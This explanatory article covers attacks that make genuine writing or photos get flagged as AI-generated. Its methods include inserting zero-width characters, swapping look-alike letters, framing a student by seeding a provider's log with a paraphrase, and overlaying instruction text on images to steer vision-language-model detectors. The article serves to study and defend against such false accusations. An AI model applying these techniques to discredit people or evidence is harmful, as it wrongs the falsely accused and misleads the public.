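# Adversarial attacks that make genuine artifacts look machine-made

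## How machine-made content is detected

An AI-content detector estimates whether a text, program, image or recording came from an AI model. Schools use detectors to check essays, platforms use them to moderate posts, and some employers use them in hiring. Most research on attacking detectors concerns evasion, in which someone alters machine-made content so that it passes as human work. The opposite attack alters a genuine artifact, meaning something a person made or a device captured, until a detector classifies it as machine-made.

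Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a simple attack. They inserted zero-width characters, which are Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen, into documents written by people. The documents looked the same to a reader, but the share that one detector flagged as machine-made rose from about 1% to 98%. Four of the other eight detectors in the study flagged practically none of the altered documents. Whether an attack works depends on what the detector measures, which may be learned patterns of style, the predictability of the wording, a hidden mark from the generator, or a record of where the file came from.

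### Style and predictability

A trained classifier is a neural network that developers fit to many human and machine-made items of known origin, adjusting it until it gives high scores to the machine-made ones and low scores to the rest. The developers don't specify which features to use, so the score may depend on word choice, the fine texture of an image, or some accident of the training collection. RADAR, one of the classifiers that Shill and Nandi tested, was trained in competition with a paraphraser, a second model that rewrites machine text to escape detection. A flag from any such classifier means that the item looks more like the machine-made examples than the human ones.

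It is often unclear what a detector's score measures. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The figure could be the probability that an AI model wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look AI-like, a rank against a reference collection, or a raw score that the software has rescaled to look like a probability.

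Likelihood detectors use a language model as a measuring instrument. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. The detector runs the model over a finished text x of n tokens and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens actually there:

L(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Predictable text has a high L, the average log-probability that a language model gives each token. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e^(−L) and is low for predictable text. The method works because language models write by picking tokens they rate as probable, while people make less predictable choices. Among newer versions, Binoculars compares the scores of two related models, and DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the likelihood falls. Even with these versions, a flag shows only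 that the text is of a predictable kind.

People write predictable prose too, especially in a second language or a technical field. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and all of these flags were false positives, meaning flags on genuine artifacts. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI involvement made the essays look more human to the detectors. Those detectors are old and the figures do not carry over to current ones, but the experiment shows that a text's predictability does not always indicate whether a machine wrote it.

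### Thresholds and error rates

Classifiers and likelihood detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which content is flagged. Suppose five genuine essays score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five machine-made essays score 35, 60, 75, 80 and 90. With a threshold of 50, the detector flags four of the five machine-made essays, a true-positive rate of 80%. It also flags one of the five genuine essays, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 72 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but it also reduces the true-positive rate to 60%.

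AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The ten essays make 25 such pairs, and the machine-made essay scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold people use. In Shill and Nandi's tests on unaltered text, RADAR had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars, 0.874 against 0.854. With both thresholds set to flag 1% of human documents, Binoculars caught 74% of the machine-made texts and RADAR caught 24%.

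Better engineering can narrow the trade-off only so far. Schnell treats human and machine writing as two lotteries over all possible texts, with probabilities P_H(x) and P_A(x). If the two sources are equally common, no detector can have an average error below

½ × (1 − TV), where TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|.

The total variation (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time if human and machine texts are equally likely. Longer texts are usually easier to classify because they give the detector more evidence.

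The false-positive rate that a vendor or researcher quotes comes from calibration. Shill and Nandi took half of their unaltered human documents, set each threshold at the score that 99% of them fell below, and checked it on the other half. Across the nine detectors, the thresholds flagged close to the intended 1% of the held-out human documents, with 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in another. But the quoted rate is reliable only for text like the calibration sample. When Shill and Nandi cut documents down to 50 words without otherwise changing the wording, RADAR flagged 61% of the human ones at the same threshold. In the ten-essay example, this would be like a new class of genuine essays each scoring 25 points higher, so that a threshold of 50 flags three in five instead of one in five. An attacker who wants false positives tries to cause this kind of shift.

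On ordinary text, current classifiers rarely flag human writing as machine-made. *IdeaLens* (2026) introduces a detector of the same name and tests it on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged one page, and three others, including the commercial Pangram 4, flagged none. The researchers used pages from 2019 because they suspected that some of their newer "human" pages were AI-written. Such contamination also affects calibration. If more than 1% of a supposedly human sample is machine-made, a threshold set at the 99th percentile of its scores may land among the machine scores, and the detector will then miss more machine-made text than it should.

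### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in its output for a matching detector to read later. The main example is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. For images, a neural network called the encoder adds a slight pattern to the pixels of the finished picture. A second network, the decoder, scores later copies for whether the pattern is present. If the copy is in good enough condition, the decoder also recovers a hidden message that distinguishes one customer or deployment from another. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, one encoder can serve all of Google's image models, and in principle it could mark a photograph just as easily.

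SynthID's text version watermarks text as the model writes it. At each step, several candidate tokens compete in rounds scored by pseudorandom functions, and the winner becomes the next token. Any single choice looks ordinary, but over a long passage the choices show a statistical bias that the matching detector can measure.

A watermark flag means that a file carries a particular provider's mark, which is narrower than saying the file resembles machine-made content. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to a service that checks files for the company's signals, tells users to treat a detection as evidence of that specific signal and "not a complete history of a file". OpenAI's public checking page similarly looks for signs that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", and processing covers more than generating.

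Genuine files should rarely match a watermark by chance, because the designers choose the signal and can test for it directly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a billion genuine files would yield ten million false positives, so DeepMind sets its thresholds to keep the rate well below that. Rijo reports a test at a 0.1% false-positive rate in which the version of SynthID for outside partners still detected 99.72% of watermarked images after severe cropping, compression and similar damage.

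Text watermarks are much weaker. OpenAI can detect its watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, but in only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the technology as early, with significant limitations. The company is introducing it because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Information Age reported that Anthropic has pledged to watermark Claude's text too.

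Error rates measured in the laboratory may not hold in public use. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool afterwards. The evidence that the images were genuine rests at least partly on the posters' word, so the case is suggestive but not conclusive. Some errors also arise after the watermark decoder has run, when a chatbot reports the result. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Google's Gemini chatbot contradicted itself about whether one video file had a SynthID mark, apparently because it mixed up results within a conversation.

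### Signed records and logs

The remaining approach looks for a record of the content's origin instead of analyzing its style. C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines such a record. Software or a camera that follows the standard attaches a manifest stating how the file was made and edited, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and later tampering invalidates it. Older photo metadata such as Exif has no signature, so anyone can rewrite it.

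An image generator can sign a C2PA manifest stating that an AI model made the picture, and a camera or phone can sign one stating that it captured the scene. A signer can also attach a manifest to a file that already exists. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid manifest does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in the manifest depends on trust in the signer. A C2PA flag therefore means only that the signer states that AI was used. OpenAI's service reports a detection only when the manifest is valid, names OpenAI as its issuer and lists an AI-generation step.

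A screenshot, a change of format or an upload can remove a manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore pairs manifests with SynthID, a watermark that carries less detail but survives more handling.

A provider can also store what its models produce and search that log when someone submits a suspect item. Krishna and colleagues proposed this for text in 2023. For images and audio, the usual tool is a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the file and compares with codes in a database. Exact ("hard") fingerprints match only identical files. "Soft" fingerprints tolerate small edits, but two unrelated files can have the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches. A flag under this method is a claim that the log holds the item or something very close to it.

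### Adversarial examples and access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's verdict. For an image x whose score s(x) is below the threshold t, the attacker looks for a change δ, too small for a viewer to notice, that raises the score s(x + δ) above t. In text, the change may affect characters, words or whole sentences.

Developers often defend a detector by training it on tampered examples, but they tend to think only about evasion. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) retrained a classifier on untouched human texts, untouched AI texts and tampered AI texts, with no tampered human texts. The paper does not report how the retrained classifier handled human writing with odd characters in it, but a classifier trained this way could plausibly learn that tampering itself is a sign of a machine.

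An attacker's method for finding the right change depends on their access to the detector. With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's internal weights and can calculate which direction to change each pixel to raise the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit items and see the results, so they must try many variants and keep those that help. An attacker with neither can build the attack against a different detector, and it may also work on the target. Shill and Nandi's detectors are all publicly downloadable, which would have allowed white-box attacks, but the zero-width trick follows a fixed recipe and only requires knowing which detector the victim will face.

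Black-box access to watermark detectors has recently become easy to get. In January 2026 Young and colleagues warned of "oracle attacks", in which someone learns about a watermark by repeatedly querying its decoder, and advised adding safeguards before opening such tools to the public. On 7 October *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site for Google's SynthID Detector. The site is open to everyone and reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). OpenAI limits how fast customers can query its checking service and tells them not to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer the watermark.

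Signed records resist this kind of search because adjusting pixels cannot produce a valid signature. To attach a false manifest to a genuine photograph, an attacker needs a signing key or a signer willing or careless enough to sign it.

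## What counts as making the genuine look machine-made

All of these methods can flag a genuine file, often without anyone intending it. An induced false positive is one that someone caused on purpose. A case qualifies only if a person or device produced the artifact, someone acted to get it flagged, a detector then flagged it, and the content is still recognizable as the original.

The purpose matters because people often change files for other reasons and happen to raise a detector's score. If a picture editor compresses a photograph to make the file smaller and a detector flags it, the flag is an accident. Whether a detector flags the file also matters, because many attempts fail. An essay altered with the zero-width characters that Shill and Nandi tested could be an induced false positive at one detector and a failed attempt at another.

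The condition about content excludes swaps, such as replacing a photograph with a generated picture, because a flag on the replacement is correct. This condition has no exact boundary. Adding invisible characters to an essay leaves its wording intact, but having a chatbot rewrite every sentence preserves only the argument, and "machine-made" becomes a reasonable description of the prose.

### Spoofing and reversal attacks

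Researchers who work on text usually call this kind of attack spoofing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for producing human-written text that a detector classifies as AI-generated. This is broader than "induced false positive" suggests, because the attacker may write the text from scratch, with no earlier version to compare it with. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker tries to damage a company's reputation by writing derogatory text that a detector will attribute to the company's language model. In work on watermarks, "spoofing" often has the narrower meaning of putting a generator's watermark on content that the generator did not make.

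The term "spoofing" caught on quickly, but at first it was classified awkwardly. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gave spoofing its own heading next to paraphrasing and other attacks, but introduced them all as schemes "designed to evade detection", even though spoofing aims to trigger detection.

Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, use the term "reversal" attacks for those that make authentic images, audio or video appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. An attacker can do either by changing a file's manifest, its watermark or the content itself. Young and colleagues call these attacks sociotechnical because they exploit the way people interpret a result. Such an attack can succeed even when every tool works as designed, if viewers infer more from an accurate label than it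 supports.

Their glossary instead counts media as synthetic if AI has generated or modified it, so a photograph with one corner retouched by AI would qualify. Most people would still call that a photograph of the event. For an induced false positive, the content must still be recognizably what the camera recorded.

### Accidental false positives

Evasion starts with machine-made content, so it is easy to tell apart from an induced false positive. Accidental false positives are harder to distinguish from induced ones, because the file may look the same whether or not anyone intended the result.

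The best-known accidental cases come from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 second-language essays from the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as machine-written, but only about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

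The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays "as if written by a non-native speaker". The average share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. This is nearly a method of attack, but ChatGPT did the rewriting, so the flags were not entirely false. AI involvement alone does not explain the rise, since fewer TOEFL essays were flagged after ChatGPT enriched them, but the simpler vocabulary probably does.

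Most of those older detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the samples were small. Schnell cites a contrary result from Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and found no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native writers. But the systematic review *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. Neither finding shows how the newest detectors perform on second-language writing. The near-zero rates in *IdeaLens* are encouraging, but they come from general web pages.

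Detectors can also flag genuine text by accident when it is short. Shill and Nandi found that text length and the choice of generator changed detectors' results more than any of their attacks did, and that false accusations were concentrated in short texts. A detector can therefore flag a single genuine paragraph that no one has attacked.

Image detectors also still make such mistakes. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They made two AI-edited versions of each of 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war from credible outlets. For the light edit, they asked a chatbot to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike. They counted any score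 of 50% or more as a flag.

| Detector | Real images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily edited images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(For Hive's result on heavy edits, the audit gives both a count of nine images, which would be 60%, and a rate of 73%.)

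The detectors flagged real images in 10 of 75 checks, or 13.33%. The two that never flagged a real image were also the worst at catching heavy edits, which is the usual trade-off of a cautious threshold. The individual percentages are rough because the test used only 15 images, all from one war, and the free or cheapest version of each tool.

Two of the companies gave explanations that an attacker could also use. ScamAI's co-founder said that detectors generally need high-resolution images. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, and noted that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Someone who wanted a false positive could deliberately shrink, compress or blur a photograph.

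An accuser may not need to alter the file if some detector already flags it. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 real images, so an accuser free to choose among the five tools could have found a flag for at least 40% of them. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, at least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays. Choosing a detector for its flag is dishonest, but it does not induce a false positive, because the tool was already making that error.

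People can exploit an error of this kind, as they did with a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. Netanyahu posted it to counter rumors that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users then shared a result from Hive's detector that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some said this proved he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other images of the café confirmed the video was authentic. They think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the error. Nothing suggests that whoever made the edit wanted a detector to flag the video, so the error looks accidental.

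### Bare denials and accurate labels

Someone can also call a genuine recording fake without altering the file or consulting a detector. If the public knows that convincing fakes are common, a bare denial may be enough to create doubt. The benefit to the person denying it is called the liar's dividend. An induced false positive adds what looks like independent evidence, because skeptics can run the altered file through the same detector and get the same result.

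In other cases, AI has edited a genuine item and the detector correctly flags the edit. According to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*, a reporter posted a picture of a campaign event after sharpening it with ChatGPT. Labeling the picture as AI-edited would be accurate and would not involve an attack, but a label saying that AI had generated the event would be false.

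Detectors often blur this distinction. ScamAI's co-founder told Blachez and colleagues that his company classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder said its base model looks for images that AI has generated entirely or edited heavily. The two companies could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same retouched photograph and both be right by their own standards.

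Text has the same problem. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment by Wang and colleagues on letters written by people. Before editing, 97% to 100% of the letters passed as human. After ChatGPT polished them, 75% to 85% were flagged, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence. The flag is correct if it means that the author used AI, but a false positive if it means that AI wrote the letter.

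### What attackers want

The most direct aim is to discredit a person. A flag can support an accusation that a student cheated on an essay or that a reporter fabricated a photograph. A related aim is to discredit evidence. The attacker may not care who recorded a video as long as people stop believing what it shows.

An attacker may also want to blame an AI system. A flag from a general classifier is of limited use for this, because the label "AI-generated" does not identify which company's model was responsible. A forged watermark or a match in a provider's log would point to a particular company.

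Finally, an attacker may want to discredit the detector itself. If a tool flags several well-known photographs that everyone accepts as real, people may start to ignore it, even when it correctly flags a fake. Unlike someone trying to discredit the photographer, this attacker wants the victim to be able to prove that the photographs are genuine.

### How they can bring about a flag

An attacker with access to a file can alter it before anyone checks it, for instance in a shared document or on the way to a publisher. Without that access, they can download a public copy, alter it and circulate the result. The second method is easier, but it leaves the owner's file unchanged.

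Some attackers may add a mark instead of altering the content. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) examines detectors built on vision-language models, which process images and text together and can be misled by words or logos on an image. The researchers overlaid authenticity labels, instructions to give a certain answer, and file paths containing the desired verdict, and used pairs of random words as a control. They also added a Getty Images logo to suggest that a picture was real and a Google Gemini logo to suggest that it was fake.

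A logo can also mislead people. The fact-checking project Annie Lab (2025) identified a video as the work of Google's Veo generator, but noted that the visible Veo mark was not conclusive because anyone can add such a logo to authentic footage. The project also relied on a Google search result that described the video as made with Google's AI. A pasted logo that fools viewers but no detector is still a deception, but it does not produce a false positive.

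An attacker can also pass a genuine file through an AI tool. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which a trivial edit gives a real photograph an accurate but misleading AI label.

It is also possible to leave the artifact alone and change what the detector compares it with. Sadasivan and colleagues demonstrated this against Krishna and colleagues' log search, which matches texts by meaning. Suppose a teacher wants to frame a student:

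1. The teacher asks the provider's chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay.
2. The provider automatically stores the paraphrase in its log.
3. The teacher submits the original essay for checking.
4. The detector finds the similar paraphrase in the log and flags the essay.

The attack worked every time in the experiments and requires no access to the log. The student's file never changes, so the definition requires a deliberate act but not an alteration to the file.

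Sadasivan and colleagues also considered a malicious co-author who adds a short passage to a joint document. To simulate this, they took 200 long news passages written by people, found the one each detector rated most machine-like, and placed it in front of the other human-written passages. This lowered the AUROC of every trained classifier and likelihood detector they tested. The combined documents were entirely human-written, so any flag on them was false. But the added passage could be as long as the original, and at that length it is doubtful that the result is still the same document.

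### Hard cases

Suppose a rival inserts invisible characters into a colleague's draft, and the colleague's employer runs it through a detector that reacts to them. This is a clear induced false positive. Proving it may be difficult because, as Shill and Nandi note, human text routinely picks up invisible characters, formatting changes and grammar corrections in ordinary use. Finding the characters would explain the flag but wouldn't show who put them there or why. Some detectors remove such characters before scoring. *IdeaLens* strips out zero-width spaces and lookalike letters, so the rival's attempt would probably fail there.

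A person who deliberately writes like a chatbot is a less obvious case. A detector would be right to call the text "machine-like" but wrong to call it "machine-made". Schnell similarly distinguishes classifying a text from establishing how someone produced it. If the writer wants the text flagged, perhaps to embarrass an AI company, the result is an induced false positive and also fits Sadasivan and colleagues' meaning of spoofing. If the writer just likes the style, the false positive is accidental. In both cases, the writer can't defend the text by producing a less machine-like original, because the flagged text is the original.

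An innocent user who runs a grammar tool is not carrying out an attack, even if a detector flags the result. If the tool only fixed commas and spelling, the flag is an accidental false positive. If it used a language model to rewrite sentences, the flag may be a correct report of AI editing, depending on what the detector is supposed to detect. A malicious colleague who ran the same tool on the same draft would be carrying out an attack, but the resulting file could be identical, so no detector could distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

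Young and colleagues describe the case of a synthetic twin, in which an attacker feeds a real photograph into an image generator and gets back a similar picture. A detector identifies the new picture as synthetic. The attacker then falsely claims that this picture is the original and uses the detector's result to dispute the photograph. The result is not a false positive, because the file the detector examined was machine-made.

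The same twin could cause a false positive in a different kind of detector. If the provider logs the images its generator makes and searches the log with soft fingerprints, the real photograph might be close enough to the stored twin to match it. The detector would then flag the photograph itself, much as the log-based text detector flagged the student's essay. So making a twin counts as inducing a false positive only if the detector flags the real photograph.

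### How the problem differs from evasion

In evasion, the person who disguises a machine-made text usually also has the undisguised version, and has every reason to delete it because it would incriminate them. With an induced false positive, the clean original may survive on the author's computer or the photographer's memory card, and its owner has a strong motive to produce it. Anyone can then compare the two files and run the detector on the clean one. If the flag disappears, attention shifts to what changed between them.

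This remedy works best against altered copies. It fails against an accidental false positive and against the teacher's attack on the log, because in both cases the untouched original is flagged too. It also fails if the attacker altered the only copy. Even when two versions exist, an accuser can say that the owner made the "clean" one afterwards. Young and colleagues argue that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real image is fake.

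The attack may succeed even if the flag is soon corrected. A false accusation that a photo is machine-made, raised on the eve of a vote, can influence voters before the photographer finds the original file.

Someone evading detection has to get past whichever detector the checker chooses, and may face several, while an accuser needs only one flag from a tool that the audience trusts. Disagreements between detectors are easy to find. At least one of five detectors disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 images that Blachez and colleagues tested.

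## Altered writing and code

An edit can get human writing flagged without changing how it reads. It has to make the text more predictable to the language model that scores it if the detector is likelihood-based, or add features associated with machine writing if the detector is a trained classifier. Researchers rarely measure either effect because they usually alter only the machine-written texts in a test. Shill and Nandi altered the human texts too, so their results are the best evidence on which edits could get human writing falsely flagged.

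### A test that altered both sides

Shill and Nandi drew 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. The RAID sample covers eight kinds of writing and eleven generators, and each document comes in eleven altered versions. DetectRL has four kinds of writing, four generators and a different set of edits, to which they added zero-width characters.

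Seven of the nine detectors rely on likelihood. The simplest scores a text by L, its average log-probability. Log-rank is similar but uses each token's position in the model's list of candidates instead of its probability. The others are Binoculars; Lastde, which treats the token likelihoods as a time series; and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker form of DetectGPT, each using a different language model. The other two detectors, RADAR and a version of the RoBERTa language model, are trained classifiers.

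Each detector used one threshold throughout, set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. At its threshold of −0.869 on RAID, Binoculars flagged 6 of 720 unaltered human documents and 531 of 720 machine-written ones. After the researchers inserted zero-width characters into the human documents, Binoculars flagged 886 of 1,440, or 62%, at the same threshold. The table gives the share of human documents in RAID that each detector flagged after four kinds of edit.

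| Detector | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | Paraphrase | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Lastde | 10% | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 2% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0% | 13% | 15% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0% | 70% | 7% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
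| RoBERTa | 0% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

The other seven edits (extra spaces, changed capitals, new paragraph breaks, missing articles, alternative spellings, misspellings and changed numbers) had little effect, leaving every detector's false-positive rate at 2% or less.

### Invisible characters

Zero-width characters split words into pieces that a language model can easily predict. Suppose a model treats "lantern" as one token and gives it a log-probability of −7 in some sentence. Placing a zero-width character between each pair of letters turns the word into 13 tokens, made up of seven letters and six hidden characters. The later letters are easy to predict from the earlier ones, and the hidden characters soon become predictable because they follow a regular pattern. If the 13 tokens together still have a log-probability of about −7, their average is about −0.5, so a detector that averages over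 tokens scores the word as far more predictable. These figures are invented, and Shill and Nandi did not test the explanation, but it fits their finding that log-likelihood and log-rank, which both take a plain average, flagged the largest number of human-written documents.

The edit also affects human text more than machine text. Shill and Nandi measured the shift in units of the detector's normal gap between the two:

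Δ(C) = average over C of [S(xₐ) − S(x)] / [mean S(M) − mean S(H)]

Adding zero-width characters moved the detector's score for human-written text 2.3 units towards "machine", but moved the score for machine-written text only 1.4 units. The two groups started one unit apart, so the edit left them about 0.1 units apart, with both scoring far higher than before.

On DetectRL, the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human documents. Lastde flagged 68% on DetectRL and 10% on RAID, while Binoculars flagged 31% on DetectRL and 62% on RAID. An attacker could therefore expect the alterations to fool the simplest detectors but couldn't predict how often they would fool the others.

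The language model a detector uses can matter more than the detector's design. Using GPT-Neo, the log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 2%. Fast-DetectGPT measures how far the likelihood would fall if some words changed, so making every token easy to predict may not raise its score. But when Shill and Nandi switched it to a pair of Falcon-7B models, the default in its reference implementation, it flagged 99.9%. On DetectRL, the same switch raised the rate from 1% to 99%.

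The Falcon pair performs better on unaltered text, raising the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.854 on RAID and from 0.902 to 0.942 on DetectRL. Shill and Nandi conclude that a stronger detector is a less reliable basis for accusations. One upgrade is too little evidence for such a general claim, since the Falcon models differ from GPT-Neo in more than strength. Still, the result is a reason to retest an upgraded detector on altered human text.

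Some of the zeros in the table depend on the strict threshold. RADAR flagged no documents with zero-width characters, whether written by humans or machines. But the altered machine documents scored higher than most unaltered human ones, with an AUROC of 0.96, and the altered human documents scored nearly as high as the altered machine ones. If a school accepted a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 1%, RADAR would probably flag most of the altered essays.

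### What the usual test hides

The usual robustness test compares altered machine text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi computed that figure and a second one, in which both sides carry the same edit a:

AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

On unaltered RAID text, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752. When only the machine text contained zero-width characters, its score (AUROC₁) was 0.996, because the detector was recognizing those characters rather than machine writing. When both the human and machine text contained them, its score (AUROC₂) was 0.576, not much better than guessing.

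The pattern was general. The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit across the two collections, and 31 of those increases were statistically significant. The two-sided AUROC never rose significantly, and it fell significantly in 93 combinations.

AUROC₂ alone is not enough either. An edit that raised every document's score by the same amount would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, even if it pushed every human document above the threshold. Measuring false accusations requires keeping the threshold fixed and counting the altered human documents that cross it. The original DetectRL study did alter human text, but it compared that text with unaltered machine text and chose a new threshold for each condition, so it could not show whether the alterations changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

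### Look-alike letters

Many Cyrillic and Greek letters look the same as Latin ones. An attacker can replace the "a" in an English essay with the Cyrillic "а" without a reader noticing, but a language model will process a different character. These substitutions caused false positives in different detectors than zero-width characters did. Lastde flagged 71% of the altered human documents as machine-written and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 flagged 70%, while log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars flagged practically none.

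Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate fell from 70% with GPT-2 to 13% with the larger GPT-2 XL and 1% with GPT-Neo. With the Falcon pair, it was 23%. The three GPT models split text into tokens the same way, so the difference between them must come from the probabilities they assign. GPT-2, the weakest model, produced the most false positives this time, which is another reason to doubt that stronger detectors are always more vulnerable.

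Zero-width characters made three of the nine detectors in the table flag most human documents, and look-alike letters did the same with two others. Neither method worked on the trained classifiers at the strict threshold. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the victim will face therefore can't rely on either method. Shill and Nandi did not test the two together.

### Paraphrases and synonyms

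Paraphrasing human text can also make detectors label it machine-written, though less reliably. Shill and Nandi used DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing, which changed 96% of word positions. The detectors flagged between 0% and 20% of the rewritten human documents. DIPPER seems to leave its own patterns in the text it rewrites. These flags are arguably correct, because a model chose most of the words.

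Machine translation can have a similar effect. DetectRL includes documents that a machine translated into another language and back. RADAR flagged 37% of the human-written ones, but no other detector flagged more than about 1%.

Synonym swaps, by contrast, make text look more human-like. The edit replaced about a fifth of the words, usually with less common ones, which made the text less predictable. On Binoculars, machine text moved 0.74 units towards "human" and human text moved 0.30. Binoculars then caught 30% of machine-written documents, down from 74%, and flagged almost no human ones. The swaps had little effect on the trained classifiers. Swaps of this kind are therefore useful for evading detection but not for making genuine writing look machine-made.

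An attacker could try the reverse, replacing a writer's unusual words with common ones. That should raise L, much as simpler vocabulary probably did when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite American essays. But neither that experiment nor Shill and Nandi's shows how many human documents a detector would flag if an attacker swapped in a few well-chosen common words.

### Cleaning the text

Software can undo the character tricks before a detector scores the text. Shill and Nandi's procedure deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that turns variant forms of a character into the plain one. An optional step reduces repeated spaces to one.

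The repair exactly restored 97% of the documents altered with zero-width characters, and the log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. The remaining documents differed from the originals only because NFKC also converted some of the original characters.

Look-alike letters are harder to reverse, because the table has to contain the letters the attacker used. Shill and Nandi's table reversed 99.3% of the substitutions in RAID, whose attack it was built to match, but only 61.8% of those in DetectRL. Even on RAID, it restored just 31% of documents exactly, largely because it lacked one Cyrillic version of the capital "I".

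Repairing text with a longer table can cause new false positives. The full Unicode list of confusable characters has 1,861 entries that map to ordinary keyboard characters, and it reversed 98% of the DetectRL substitutions. But it also changed 15% of the unaltered RAID documents, compared with 3% for the short table, sometimes replacing one legitimate letter with another. Four of the nine detectors then flagged more unaltered human documents as machine-written than before.

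The experiments used only English. Some languages, including Persian, use zero-width characters legitimately, and a table that replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would damage a quotation in Russian. Someone checking text in several languages would need to adapt the procedure, or have it show a reviewer which characters it found instead of silently removing them.

Cleaning can't restore the original words, so it recovered none of the documents altered by paraphrasing or synonyms. Shill and Nandi emphasize the synonyms because these help machine text escape detection. Paraphrasing matters more for a falsely accused writer, since it raises the false-positive rate and leaves no strange characters to find.

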